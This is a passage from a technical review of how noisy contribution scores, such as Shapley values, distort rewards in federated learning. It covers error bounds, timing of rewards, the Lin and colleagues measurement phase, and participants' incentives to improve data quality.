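times the average prize, so a median performer receives 0.69 times the average and someone at the 90th percentile 2.3 times. Their aim is effort rather than fairness, and their contestants are identical apart from luck. The result still gives a reason to avoid large jumps between ranks when nobody knows how noisy the scores are.

Exponential rules magnify errors everywhere. Cheng and colleagues use one to reward participants with rare, valuable data. Their method groups participants with similar updates, gives each group a budget and divides it in proportion to

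$$\exp(s_i/\tau)$$

where $s_i$ measures how strongly a participant's update agrees with trusted validation data. They set $\tau$ to 0.05, so a gap of 0.25 between two scores multiplies the reward by $e^5$, or about 148. The same formula means that a mistaken gap of just 0.05 gives one of two equal participants 2.7 times as much as the other. The last row of the table applies the formula to the whole pot. With the true contributions it happens to give almost exactly the fair payments, but with the server's scores participant 1 receives more than three times as much as participant 2.

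Rewards in the form of models raise a different problem. Under the rule of Sim and colleagues, each participant's reward depends on the ratio of its score to the highest score, raised to the power $\rho$. For small errors,

$$\text{relative error in reward} \approx \rho \times (\text{own relative error} - \text{top scorer's relative error})$$

Overestimating the top scorer's contribution reduces everyone else's reward but leaves the top scorer's unchanged, because it already receives the best model available. In the example, participants 1 and 2 both deserve the full model. At $\rho = 1$, participant 2 receives a model worth 54 per cent of the full one, partly because its own score is too low and partly because participant 1's is too high.

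The highest of several noisy scores is also likely to be an overestimate. Suppose ten participants contribute equally and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The top score will be about 15 per cent too high on average. At $\rho = 1$, all ten participants deserve the full model, but the models they receive will be worth only about 87 per cent of it on average. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* keeps the same reward rule, so its rewards depend on the top score in the same way.

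Lowering $\rho$ reduces relative errors in rewards, but also makes differences in contribution count for less. When $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the value of participant 2's model rises from 54 to 73 per cent of the full model's value. Participant 3 deserves 20 per cent and receives 31 at $\rho = 1$, whereas it deserves 45 per cent and receives 55 at $\rho = 0.5$. Its error falls from 54 to 24 per cent of the correct reward, but remains about 11 percentage points of the full model's value.

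### Negative scores

Shapley values can be negative because some participants make the model worse. Random error can also push the estimate of a small positive contribution below zero. Under proportional pay, a participant with a negative score owes money. If participant 3's score were −0.02 instead of 0.04, the formula would pay the first two participants $159 and $86 and charge the third $24. An organisation that joined to earn a reward is unlikely to agree to pay.

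One remedy is *clipping*, which replaces negative scores with zero. The payments become $143, $77 and $0. Another is *shifting*, which subtracts the lowest score from every score. The scores become 0.15, 0.09 and 0, and the payments become $137.50, $82.50 and $0.

Clipping introduces a bias in favour of participants who contribute nothing. Their scores should average zero, but clipping removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average clipped score is

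$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Suppose ten free riders join participants 1 and 2, whose scores are correct, and $\sigma$ is 0.03 for the free riders. Each free rider has an average clipped score of about 0.012, so together they take roughly 37 per cent of the pot. Without clipping, their positive and negative errors would tend to cancel.

When a participant actually harms the model, clipping also lowers the others' pay. With true contributions of 0.13, 0.12 and −0.03, the unclipped payments would be $130, $120 and −$30. Clipping changes them to $114, $106 and $0, because the $30 fine no longer helps fund the other two payments.

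Shifting can exaggerate trivial differences. *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) rescales the Shapley values in each round to

$$\frac{\phi_i - \min(\phi)}{\max(\phi) - \min(\phi)}$$

so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It uses the results to select participants for training. That is a reasonable use, because rescaling preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Proportional pay, however, depends on the ratios, which change. Scores of 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the $220 pot splits into $0, $73 and $147.

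Some utility functions rule out negative contributions. The one that Sim and colleagues use, for instance, never falls when a participant joins. Test accuracy can fall, so contributions measured by it can be negative. A server that used noisy accuracy scores in Sim and colleagues' reward rule might therefore have to raise a negative number to a power such as 0.9, and the result would not be a real number.

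Cheng and colleagues give a participant no weight if its update conflicts with the validation data. If this excludes a whole group, the other groups share its budget, so wrongly excluding a group with a positive budget raises everyone else's pay.

### From utilities to Shapley values

The errors $e_i$ often start as errors in the utilities of coalitions. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) bounds the resulting errors in Shapley values. The paper studies teams such as basketball line-ups, whose strength analysts have to estimate from past games, but its bounds apply to any utility function.

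Let $\hat v(S)$ be the server's measurement of a coalition's utility and $\hat\phi_i$ the Shapley value calculated from these measurements. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \frac{2}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} \bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2$$

The second sum covers all $2^n$ coalitions, so the bound can be very large. With ten participants and an error of 1 point in each of the 1,024 utilities, the bound allows a typical error of 4.5 points per participant.

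Errors that large require an unusual pattern, in which all the error lies in the full group and the empty coalition, with equal sizes and opposite signs. In this example, the server would have to overestimate the final model by 22.6 points, underestimate the starting model by the same amount and measure everything else perfectly. Every participant's score would then rise by 4.5 points. This worst case for scores changes no ranks, and if all participants contribute equally, it doesn't change their proportional pay either.

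Yan and colleagues also derived a bound for the average case:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \frac{6}{n}\,\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_0}\,\frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{2^n}$$

Here the total size of the error is fixed, but its pattern across coalitions is random. The constants $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ are the lowest and highest probability densities of any pattern, so their ratio is 1 if all patterns are equally likely. The last fraction is the average squared error per coalition. With ten participants and errors of 1 point, the typical error per participant is now at most 0.24 points.

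Independent errors give nearly the same result. If each of the 1,024 utilities has a standard deviation of 1 point, a participant's Shapley value has a standard deviation of 0.22 points. About 86 per cent of the variance comes from four coalitions: the empty one, the participant alone, everyone except the participant, and the full group. The Shapley formula weights these four much more heavily than mid-sized coalitions. If ten participants each contribute 5 points and share $10,000, each $1,000 payment has a standard deviation of about $32.

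Systematic errors don't average out in this way. Suppose the test set favours one participant, adding 1 point to the measured utility of every coalition that includes it. By additivity, that participant's score rises by the full point and the others' scores stay the same. Its pay rises from $1,000 to $1,176. The errors in individual utilities are no larger than before, but they all raise the same participant's score. The average-case bound covers this case only if $\kappa_1/\kappa_0$ is large enough to allow for such concentrated errors.

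Yan and colleagues also bounded the sum of the absolute errors in the Shapley values. In general, this sum can be as large as the sum of the absolute errors in all the utilities. If the server knows the utilities of the empty coalition and the full group exactly and there are at least three participants, the sum is at most $2/n$ of that amount, where $n$ is the number of participants. With ten participants, absolute errors totalling 10 points in the utilities of the other coalitions could then cause at most 2 points of total absolute error in the scores.

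### Approximately fair scores

Pejo points out that any approximation of the Shapley value gives up some of its fairness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, therefore replace exact fairness with conditions that estimates can meet. They allow each participant a tolerance of

$$t_i = \varepsilon_1 |\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2$$

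where $\varepsilon_1$ is a relative error, such as 20 per cent, and $\varepsilon_2$ is an absolute error that matters mainly for very small contributions. The relaxed conditions are:

- *Nullity.* If a participant's true Shapley value is zero, its estimate lies within $\varepsilon_2$ of zero.
- *Symmetry.* If participants $i$ and $j$ have equal Shapley values, their estimates differ by at most $t_i + t_j$.
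- *Approximate desirability.* If $i$ adds at least as much as $j$ to every coalition and more to at least one, $i$'s estimate may fall below $j$'s only by less than $t_i + t_j$.

The estimates are $(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \delta)$-Shapley fair if all three conditions hold together with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

In the $220 example, participants 1 and 2 each contribute 0.10. With a 20 per cent tolerance and no absolute allowance, their scores may differ by at most 0.04. They actually differ by 0.06, which violates symmetry. A 30 per cent tolerance would just allow this difference, and all the conditions would then hold even though participant 3's score is twice what it should be. This is because the conditions mostly compare participants with each other and don't require every score to be accurate.

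The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove is stronger, since it keeps every estimate within its own tolerance. It relies on a *fidelity score*, a signal-to-noise ratio for each participant:

$$f_i = \frac{\bigl(|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}$$

Without an absolute allowance, the fidelity score is the squared ratio of the true value to the standard deviation of the estimate. A contribution of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03 has a fidelity score of 11, while a contribution of 0.02 with the same standard deviation has a score of only 0.44. A participant that contributes nothing would score zero no matter how precise its estimate was, which is why the formula includes the allowance $\varepsilon_2$.

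Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays from its average. The probability of a deviation greater than $t$ is at most the variance divided by $t^2$. Since $t_i = \varepsilon_1(|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)$, the probability that participant $i$'s estimate misses its tolerance is at most

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}{t_i^2} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_1^2 f_i}$$

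The chance that at least one of $n$ estimates misses is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. If $f$ is the lowest fidelity score in the group, the estimates are therefore fair with

$$\delta = \frac{n}{\varepsilon_1^2 f}, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad f = \frac{n}{\varepsilon_1^2\,\delta}$$

For ten participants, a 20 per cent tolerance and 95 per cent confidence, the required fidelity score is

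$$\frac{10}{0.2^2 \times 0.05} = 5{,}000$$

If $\varepsilon_2$ is zero, the standard deviation of each estimate can be at most $1/\sqrt{5{,}000}$, or about 1.4 per cent, of the true value. If the estimates are independent, a slightly better formula from Zhou and colleagues lowers the required 5,000 only to about 4,890.

These requirements are much stricter than necessary in most cases. Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for every distribution, including those with rare but enormous errors. If the estimates were normally distributed, a fidelity score of about 197, or a standard deviation of 7.1 per cent, would be enough. Adding up the separate chances also ignores that several estimates can fall outside their tolerances at once. Keeping every estimate within its tolerance is itself more than the three conditions require. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight.

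The difference affects how much computation scoring takes, because the fidelity score grows in proportion to the number of sampled joining orders. Reaching 5,000 takes about 25 times as many orders as reaching 197. In the earlier example of three participants with Shapley values of 35, 35 and 30, the general bound requires a fidelity score of 1,500. The group has only six possible orders, yet reaching that score would take about 890 sampled orders for A or B and about 330 for C, whose marginal contributions vary less. Zhou and colleagues use such differences in an algorithm that concentrates sampling on the participant with the lowest fidelity score.

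Some published scores fall well short even of the looser standard. In Pejo and colleagues' experiment on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs, the GTG-Shapley scores had standard deviations between about 10 and 16 per cent of their averages. Treating those averages as the true values gives fidelity scores from about 39 to 105. For five participants, the required fidelity score is 2,500 under the general bound and about 166 under a normal distribution.

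A guarantee that every score is within 20 per cent of its true value also allows larger percentage errors in pay. Suppose that ten equal participants share $10,000 in proportion to their scores. If one score is 20 per cent too high and the other nine are 20 per cent too low, the first participant receives $1,429 instead of $1,000. If the errors are reversed, it receives $690.

One can test symmetry without knowing the true values. Zhou and colleagues copied 50 training examples and checked how often an example and its duplicate received estimates that differed by more than the tolerance. Methods with higher minimum fidelity scores had fewer violations. A federation could run a similar test by entering one dataset under two names, though two equal scores may still both be wrong.

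Fidelity scores also cannot detect bias, because they measure only how much an estimate varies. The guarantee assumes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true Shapley value on average. Mislabelled test data, an unrepresentative test set or a method that recombines updates instead of retraining can all violate this assumption. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the cosine-based score of the largest data holder was .556 ± .001. Treating the average of that score as the true value would give it a fidelity score well above 100,000, which would show that the score is repeatable but not that it measures the value of the data.

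A known limit on the bias $b_i$ would make it possible to extend the guarantee. Random error would then have to fit into what remains of the tolerance:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| > t_i\bigr) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}{(t_i - |b_i|)^2} \qquad \text{for } |b_i| < t_i$$

With a tolerance of 20 per cent, a bias of 10 per cent raises the required fidelity score for ten participants from 5,000 to 20,000. If the bias exceeds the tolerance, more sampling makes the server more likely to give the wrong reward.

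## What happens when rewards are paid before contributions are known?

Rewards given during training depend on contribution scores that are still uncertain. If the reward is access to the latest model, the scores can also determine which participants the server measures next, so an early error may grow instead of averaging out.

### Why some schemes don't wait

As discussed earlier, paying participants after training raises practical problems, such as who should supply the money. *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* (Wu, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) adds that participants spend resources throughout training and can leave at any time. The server also can't easily withhold a good model until the end, because in ordinary federated learning it sends everyone the current model in every round.

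Early rounds may also matter more than late ones. *Carpe Diem* (Nguyen and Hoang, 2025) describes critical learning periods near the start of training, when sparse data or missing participants can permanently harm the model. To get good data in those rounds, a server has to offer rewards when it knows least about what each participant contributes.

### How an early error grows

Lin and colleagues showed the problem with ten participants, each holding 600 randomly drawn MNIST images with correct labels. In every round, the server selected two participants with probabilities proportional to their current scores. Those two received the latest model as their reward, trained it and returned updates. The server then revised only their scores, because it had no updates from the others.

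All ten participants held the same kind and amount of data, so their scores should have stayed roughly equal, but they drifted apart. Participant 4 started ahead of participant 9, and its lead grew over the rounds. The participants' models also became unequal in accuracy.

A simple model shows how this can happen even when the participants' data do not differ. Suppose that two participants start with one point each, the server selects one per round with a probability proportional to its points, and each selection earns another point. Whoever is selected first then has a two-thirds chance of being selected again. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run, each participant's share of the points is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1, so the chance that one participant ends up with more than twice as many points as the other is two in three. More rounds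 do not correct this imbalance, whereas with equal selection chances they would bring both shares close to one half.

The server can avoid this by averaging each participant's scores over only the rounds that participant joined. A weaker feedback effect remains, because a participant whose score is low by chance gets fewer chances to correct it.

The demonstration has no control group in which the server selects participants at random. Some gap between participants would appear even with random selection, as it did for the identical participants in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. The demonstration therefore shows that equal participants can end up with unequal rewards, but not how much of the gap the feedback caused.

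Rewarding early does less damage if the server keeps measuring everyone. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, all participants send updates in every round, and the server returns sparser updates to those with low scores. In one test, three participants held different numbers of image classes. The server initially gave the one with the most classes a low score but soon corrected it.

Even so, this scheme has a feedback of its own. The server weights each update by its sender's score, then scores everyone on their similarity to the weighted aggregate. A participant with an inflated score therefore pulls the aggregate towards itself. Take two equally good participants whose updates have the same length and a cosine of $c$ with each other. If their current scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, their similarities to the aggregate, rescaled to add up to 1, differ by

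$$\frac{1-c}{1+c}\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

With $c = 0.5$, each new measurement shows a third of the old gap. Xu and colleagues give the previous score a weight of 0.95, so the gap would halve about every 12 rounds. If the updates are at right angles ($c = 0$), the new measurement equals the old gap, so the error never disappears. Low scorers also start the next round from a poorer model, which may make their next update look worse.

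### Measuring first

Lin and colleagues propose separating measurement from reward. In the first phase, everyone takes part in every round and receives the same model, while the server averages each participant's scores. Once the averages have settled, the server freezes them and uses them to decide who gets the latest model.

To decide when to stop, the server compares the current averages with those from $\tau$ rounds earlier, using Hotelling's test. This is a version of the familiar *t*-test that handles several averages at once. Let $\psi_t$ be the list of average scores after $t$ rounds and $S$ the covariance matrix of the scores from individual rounds, which records how much they vary and how they move together. The test statistic is

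$$T^2 = t\,(\psi_t - \psi_{t-\tau})^{\top} S^{-1} (\psi_t - \psi_{t-\tau})$$

A large value is evidence that the averages are still changing. The server converts it into a p-value, the probability of a value at least as large if the averages were not changing, and stops measuring once the p-value reaches a chosen level $\alpha$. Lin and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more because the server stops on a high p-value, whereas scientists usually look for one below 0.05.

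In their test with 30 participants, nine of them with partly corrupted labels, the server stopped after 55 rounds at $\alpha = 0.5$. The largest error in any participant's score, relative to the average at the end of training, was then 0.0044.

An error of 0.0044 is about 13 per cent of the average score, because the scores are small too. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues measured a coalition's utility as the cosine similarity between its update and the whole group's. The full group's utility is therefore 1, so the 30 Shapley values add up to 1 and average 0.033. The final average also includes the first 55 rounds, so some of the agreement is automatic.

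The window $\tau$ has to be longer than the number of participants tested, which would make measurement slow in a large group. Lin and colleagues therefore test a random subset, such as 10 of 30 participants with a window of 15 rounds, and got similar p-values. Missing participants also slow measurement. In an MNIST test with ten participants and label noise, measurement took 77 rounds when everyone attended and 103 when only a fifth did, even though attendance dropped just five rounds before the server would otherwise have stopped.

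In the experiments, the measurement phase lasted about a fifth as long as the phase that followed. If 40 per cent of participants take part in each later round, having everyone take part in the measurement phase raises total communication by about 25 per cent compared with 40 per cent participation throughout.

### Limits of the stopping rule

A high p-value means that the server has failed to detect movement in the scores, which doesn't prove that they have converged. Lin and colleagues prove that the probability of a type 1 error, which here means continuing to measure after the scores have settled, is at most $\alpha$. That error takes extra time but doesn't harm fairness. The dangerous error is stopping while the scores are still moving, and the proof doesn't bound its probability. The server repeats the test as training proceeds and stops measuring at the first high p-value.

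The statistic also tends to shrink with time. If $m$ is the average score over the last $\tau$ rounds, then

$$\psi_t - \psi_{t-\tau} = \frac{\tau}{t}\,(m - \psi_{t-\tau}), \qquad T^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{t}\,(m - \psi_{t-\tau})^{\top} S^{-1} (m - \psi_{t-\tau})$$

If the gap between recent and earlier scores and the covariance matrix stay the same, $T^2$ is half as large after 60 rounds as after 30. Part of the apparent convergence therefore occurs only because each new round changes a long average less. Comparing the last $\tau$ rounds directly with the rounds before them would be a more informative test.

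### From scores to access

In the second phase the server draws $k$ times from the list of participants in each round. The probability that a given draw picks participant $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\psi_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\psi_j/\beta}}$$

This formula is called a softmax, and $\beta$ is its *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates access on the highest scorers, while a very high one gives everyone nearly the same chance. The server may draw the same participant more than once, so the probability that participant $i$ takes part in a round is $q_i = 1 - (1-a_i)^k$.

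The exponential amplifies errors. Suppose that two participants contribute equally, but the server scores one 0.0044 too high and the other 0.0044 too low. At a temperature of 0.01, which Lin and colleagues used in one of their examples, the ratio of their selection probabilities per draw is

$$e^{0.0088/0.01} \approx 2.4$$

Money divided in proportion to the same scores would differ only 1.3-fold if both deserved the average score of 0.033.

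Lin and colleagues translate selection into *staleness*, the number of rounds since a participant last received the latest model. They give its expected value as $(1-q_i)/q_i^2$, but this formula is wrong. A participant's model is exactly $g$ rounds old if the server selected it $g$ rounds ago and has not selected it since, which has a probability of $q_i(1-q_i)^g$. Lin and colleagues leave out the first factor. Their probabilities add up to $1/q_i$ instead of 1, and the correct average is

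$$\sum_{g=0}^{\infty} g\,q_i(1-q_i)^g = \frac{1-q_i}{q_i}$$

The next table shows the results of both formulas for the misjudged pair in a group of 30. Each round has 12 draws, and the other 28 participants are correctly given equal scores.

| | Chance of selection per round | Average staleness | Staleness by the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.0044 too high | 47% | 1.1 rounds | 2.4 rounds |
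| Correct score | 33% | 2.0 rounds | 6.0 rounds |
| Score 0.0044 too low | 23% | 3.4 rounds | 14.9 rounds |

The mistake exaggerates the disadvantage of low scorers, so a server that used the published formula to limit inequality would set the temperature higher than necessary. The fairness proof still holds, because it requires only that staleness falls as the chance of selection rises.

The proof concerns the frozen scores. It shows that participants with equal scores can expect to obtain a good model equally fast, that those with higher scores can expect to get one sooner, and that raising one's score shortens the expected wait. In the table, the rule satisfies all these conditions even though it treats two equal contributors very differently.

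### Does waiting make rewards fairer?

Lin and colleagues compared their method with two schemes that act on scores from the first round. One is by Xu and colleagues. In the other, from *Game of Gradients* (Nagalapatti and Narayanam, 2021), the server selects participants by a softmax of running scores and updates only the scores of those it selects.

The main tests used 30 participants and added noise to the features in 0 to 90 per cent of each participant's data. The fairness measure is the correlation between a participant's noise level and its model's average loss during training. A higher value means participants with cleaner data tended to have better models.

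| Dataset | FedAvg | Xu and colleagues | Nagalapatti and Narayanam | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | −.020 | .556 | .551 | .647 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | .137 | .313 | .130 | .400 |
| High-frequency trading | .038 | .055 | .201 | .378 |
| Electricity demand | −.033 | .476 | .512 | .676 |
| Tissue images | .135 | .419 | .189 | .557 |

Measuring contributions first worked best on all five datasets. Further tests used label noise, missing values and unequal amounts of data. Across all the tests, Lin and colleagues' method came first in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and test, but some of its losses were large. On electricity demand with missing values, its correlation was .223, compared with .933 for Xu and colleagues' scheme. With unequal amounts of electricity data, its correlation was −.030, so rewards had almost no relation to the amount of data.

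Lin and colleagues also had five participants learn to play Atari games, with different amounts of noise in their game images or reward signals. Here the correlation is between noise and game score, so it should be negative. Their method did best in five of six settings, though in one the margin was negligible. In the sixth, *Space Invaders* with noisy images, its correlation was +.283, so noisier participants tended to have better models. The correlation for Nagalapatti and Narayanam's scheme was −.298. Both figures are imprecise, because each setting had only three runs and the standard errors were above .2.

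The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of waiting, because the schemes differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues reward participants with thinned-out updates, which sometimes kept models from converging in Lin and colleagues' tests. Nagalapatti and Narayanam designed their method to exclude irrelevant data, not to distribute rewards. Their softmax has no adjustable temperature, so a score gap of 0.1 changes the selection weight by only about 11 per cent. The method's lower fairness may therefore result partly from weak rewards rather than early ones. Running Lin and colleagues' method with and without the first phase would be a cleaner test.

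The correlation can also be high when better contributors receive very little extra reward. In the MNIST test with feature noise, participants' average accuracy during training ranged from 60.3 to 61.3 per cent, compared with 27.9 to 57.1 per cent when they trained alone. Everyone therefore benefited from joining, but participants with cleaner data received little extra reward. In the trading test, the lowest and highest averages were both 58.1 per cent.

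### Fairness and equality

Small differences are partly deliberate, since Lin and colleagues want everyone to reach an equally good model eventually. The softmax gives every participant some chance of selection, so even the lowest scorer catches up from time to time, though it may have to wait longer when the temperature is lower.

Lin and colleagues varied the temperature on MNIST. The table's second column shows the result of applying each temperature to the earlier pair of equal participants with errors of 0.0044 in opposite directions. The last column is the standard deviation of the participants' accuracy under feature noise, in percentage points.

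| Temperature | Ratio for the misjudged pair | Fairness, feature noise | Fairness, label noise | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/350 | 21.8 | .642 | .713 | 0.95 |
| 1/150 | 3.7 | .647 | .678 | 0.22 |
| 1/100 | 2.4 | .705 | .657 | 0.11 |
| 1/50 | 1.6 | .641 | .427 | 0.06 |
| 1/20 | 1.2 | .466 | .075 | 0.05 |
| 1/10 | 1.1 | .120 | .015 | 0.05 |

A high temperature protects participants from scoring errors but also removes the reward for real differences in contribution. Lin and colleagues recommend values between 1/150 and 1 under feature noise. The upper end of that range seems too high, because even at 1/10 the fairness correlation was at most .120 on all five datasets.

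The table suggests some room for compromise. With feature noise, raising the temperature from 1/150 to 1/50 cuts the misjudged pair's ratio from 3.7 to 1.6 and hardly changes the correlation. With label noise, the same change reduces the correlation by more than a third. If the type of noise is unknown, the server can't rely on one temperature to suit both.

### When settled scores are wrong

Biased scores can also stabilize. In the earlier example of five hospitals, the one with rare cases sends an update at right angles to those of the other four. With cosine utility, the Shapley values are about 0.240 for each of the four and 0.039 for the fifth. These scores would be the same in every round, so the server would have no reason to keep measuring.

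At a temperature of 0.01, which Lin and colleagues also used for their five Atari players, each common-case hospital would then be more than 500 million times as likely as the rare-disease hospital to win a given draw. The rare-disease hospital would almost never receive the latest model. The server would also stop receiving that hospital's updates, so the shared model would lose its only source of information about the rare disease. A higher temperature would help, but the server's operator would first have to realise that the low score was misleading.

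A score may also settle at a value specific to one training setup. Geimer and colleagues found that scores shift between aggregation rules, so a stable average under FedAvg may differ from a stable average under another rule. Even after an accuracy score settles, participants would get no credit for the other qualities that Pejo measured, such as attack resistance.

Lin and colleagues assume that each participant's data come from the same distribution throughout. The scores are frozen after the measurement phase and determine access for roughly five-sixths of training, so a hospital that later replaced a faulty scanner would see no benefit. They also assume that participants are honest, but a participant could stop contributing useful updates once its score was fixed. Remeasuring everyone periodically would address both problems but would require more rounds with equal rewards.

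### Later schemes

Wu and colleagues reward participants in every round, but vary how many of the others' updates each one receives. If $p_i$ is a participant's contribution score and $p_{\max}$ a ceiling chosen in advance, its share of the others' updates is

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}}\right)^{1-\kappa},\; 1\right\}$$

The server picks these updates at random, averages them with the participant's own and sends back the result. The sharing coefficient $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1, and higher values make rewards more equal. Scoring errors distort rewards much less under this formula than under a low-temperature softmax. For the pair whose scores differ 1.3-fold, the shares differ 1.3-fold at $\kappa = 0$ but only 1.14-fold at $\kappa = 0.5$, if both scores are below the ceiling.

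Early rewards affect later training because participants with low scores receive poor models, train on them and send updates that may harm everyone else's model. Wu and colleagues call this error propagation. In their theory, if even one participant contributes less than the maximum, no participant's model is guaranteed to reach the optimum, including the highest contributor's. A low score can therefore make an underestimated participant a worse contributor.

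One remedy is to give every participant the same small chance in each round of receiving a common reference model. With a 1 per cent chance, a participant starts afresh from that model about once every hundred rounds. All models then provably approach the optimum, provided that contributions don't shrink too fast. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss function, which deep networks don't have.

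Equality again involves a trade-off. On CIFAR-100 with 50 participants and unequal amounts of data, adding the 1 per cent chance improved the models, but the correlation between a participant's final accuracy and the accuracy it could reach alone fell from .88 to .61.

Wu and colleagues let participants choose the contribution score. In one test the score was the rate at which each participant took part, and it had a correlation of .94 with final accuracy. A server can measure this rate exactly, so the result shows that the reward rule works when contributions are known but leaves open what happens when the server has to estimate them.

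Several schemes from 2025 address the timing of rewards through rules or contracts. Nguyen and Hoang propose contracts that reward effort and early joining, with extra weight on the critical learning periods. This challenges the approach of Lin and colleagues, who measure contributions first and offer no differentiated rewards during the early rounds. Lin and colleagues argue that participants will share willingly at that stage because the model is not yet good enough to be worth competing for. The disagreement depends on whether participants with the best data would hold back before differentiated rewards begin. The experiments on Atari games and image tasks cannot settle this because the simulated participants could not choose to hold back.

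*Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) likewise proposes rewarding participants for both joining early and the value of their data, with an adjustable weight on each. The server can record joining dates without error, so this part of the reward avoids the problem of noisy early scores, but the value of the data still has to be estimated.

*A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025) describes a scheme in which the server offers contracts suited to different types of participant, such as those with more or less data, before it knows who belongs to which type. After several rounds of training, the server has better estimates and revises the contracts. It can therefore correct early mistakes during training, which it could not do with frozen scores.

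Other schemes still reward participants in every round without a measurement phase. In *Blockchain-based Framework for Scalable and Incentivized Federated Learning* (2025), a program on a blockchain rewards participants whose updates point in roughly the same direction as the aggregate. These rewards don't by themselves determine who gets the latest model, so they avoid the feedback in Lin and colleagues' demonstration. But they still have the weaknesses of the alignment score. Even a participant that sends random noise would usually score slightly above zero and could collect a reward in nearly every round.

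## How do participants respond when rewards rest on wrong scores?

A participant that expects its score to be wrong can leave the federation, spend less on its data or try to manipulate the score. Simple economic models predict all three responses. Evidence about real participants is scarce, because few federations pay by measured contribution.

### Paying for better data

Suppose that a hospital can raise the quality $q$ of its data, for instance by having a second doctor check the labels. This costs it $\tfrac{c}{2}q^2$, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The server's score for the hospital is

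$$s = a + bq + e$$

where $e$ is a random error that averages zero, $b$ is how strongly the score responds to quality, and $a$ is the score that worthless data would get. An accurate score would have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If the server pays $w$ per point, the hospital's expected profit is

$$w(a + bq) - \tfrac{c}{2}q^2$$

Profit peaks where one more point of quality earns as much as it costs, which means $wb = cq$, or

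$$q^* = \frac{wb}{c}$$

The size of the random error doesn't appear in this formula, so a risk-neutral participant, one that cares only about its average profit, makes the same effort whether the scores are precise or very noisy. With a price of $100 per point and $c = 10$, it chooses a quality of 10 and spends $500. If the score rises by only half of each improvement ($b = 0.5$), it chooses a quality of 5. The constant $a$ doesn't affect effort, but it pays participants even if they contribute nothing.

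A server that knew $b$ could restore the lost effort by doubling the price, but to estimate $b$ it would need to know the true quality of at least some participants' data. A fixed pot makes the problem worse because the server can't raise the price for everybody. The fixed pot also weakens the incentive slightly. When five equal participants share a pot, a 1 per cent rise in one participant's score raises that participant's pay by only about 0.8 per cent.

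### What clean labels would earn

In the label-noise experiment by Pejo and colleagues, the cosine-based shares under FedAvg were .215 for clean labels and .173 for random ones. From a pot of $100, those shares would pay $21.50 and $17.30. A participant with random labels would therefore lose money by correcting them if the work cost more than about $4. Without spending anything on labelling, it would still get 80 per cent of what a participant with clean labels gets.

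The incentive is weakest where the data are already fairly good. The next table is based on a hypothetical pot of $10,000, with 10,000 images per participant. About a tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so each step in the table means correcting about 2,250 labels.

| Reduction in random labels | Extra pay | Extra pay per corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 75% | $200 | 8.9 cents |
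| From 75% to 50% | $130 | 5.8 cents |
| From 50% to 25% | $70 | 3.1 cents |
| From 25% to 0% | $20 | 0.9 cents |

To find the last 2,250 wrong labels, a participant would probably have to check all 10,000 images, for an extra $20.

These figures compare different participants in one federation. If one of them cleaned its data, the aggregate and everyone's scores would change. The figures also leave out the benefit of a better shared model, which may be a stronger reason to clean data than the payment. With GTG-Shapley, the payments for clean and random labels differed by only $1.40 out of a $100 pot. Each payment varied by about $3 between runs, so the average return on cleaning could be zero.

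### Risk and the decision to join

Random error starts to matter when participants dislike uncertain pay. A common way to model this is to subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the pay, which here is $w^2\sigma^2$ if the score's error has standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$w(a+bq) - \tfrac{c}{2}q^2 - \tfrac{r}{2}w^2\sigma^2$$

A larger $r$ means a stronger dislike of risk. The penalty is the same at every level of quality, so a participant that joins still chooses $q = wb/c$, but joining is less attractive. In the example with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the hospital earns $1,000 and spends $500, which leaves $500. If the score has a standard deviation of 3 points and $r$ is 0.005, the penalty is $225 and joining is worth only $275. A hospital that could make $300 elsewhere would then not join, although it would have joined if the scores were precise.

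The server can respond by linking pay less closely to the score and making up the difference with a fixed payment. If each point of quality is worth $V$ to the federation, the price that maximises the total benefit after costs and risk is

$$w = \frac{Vb}{b^2 + rc\sigma^2}$$

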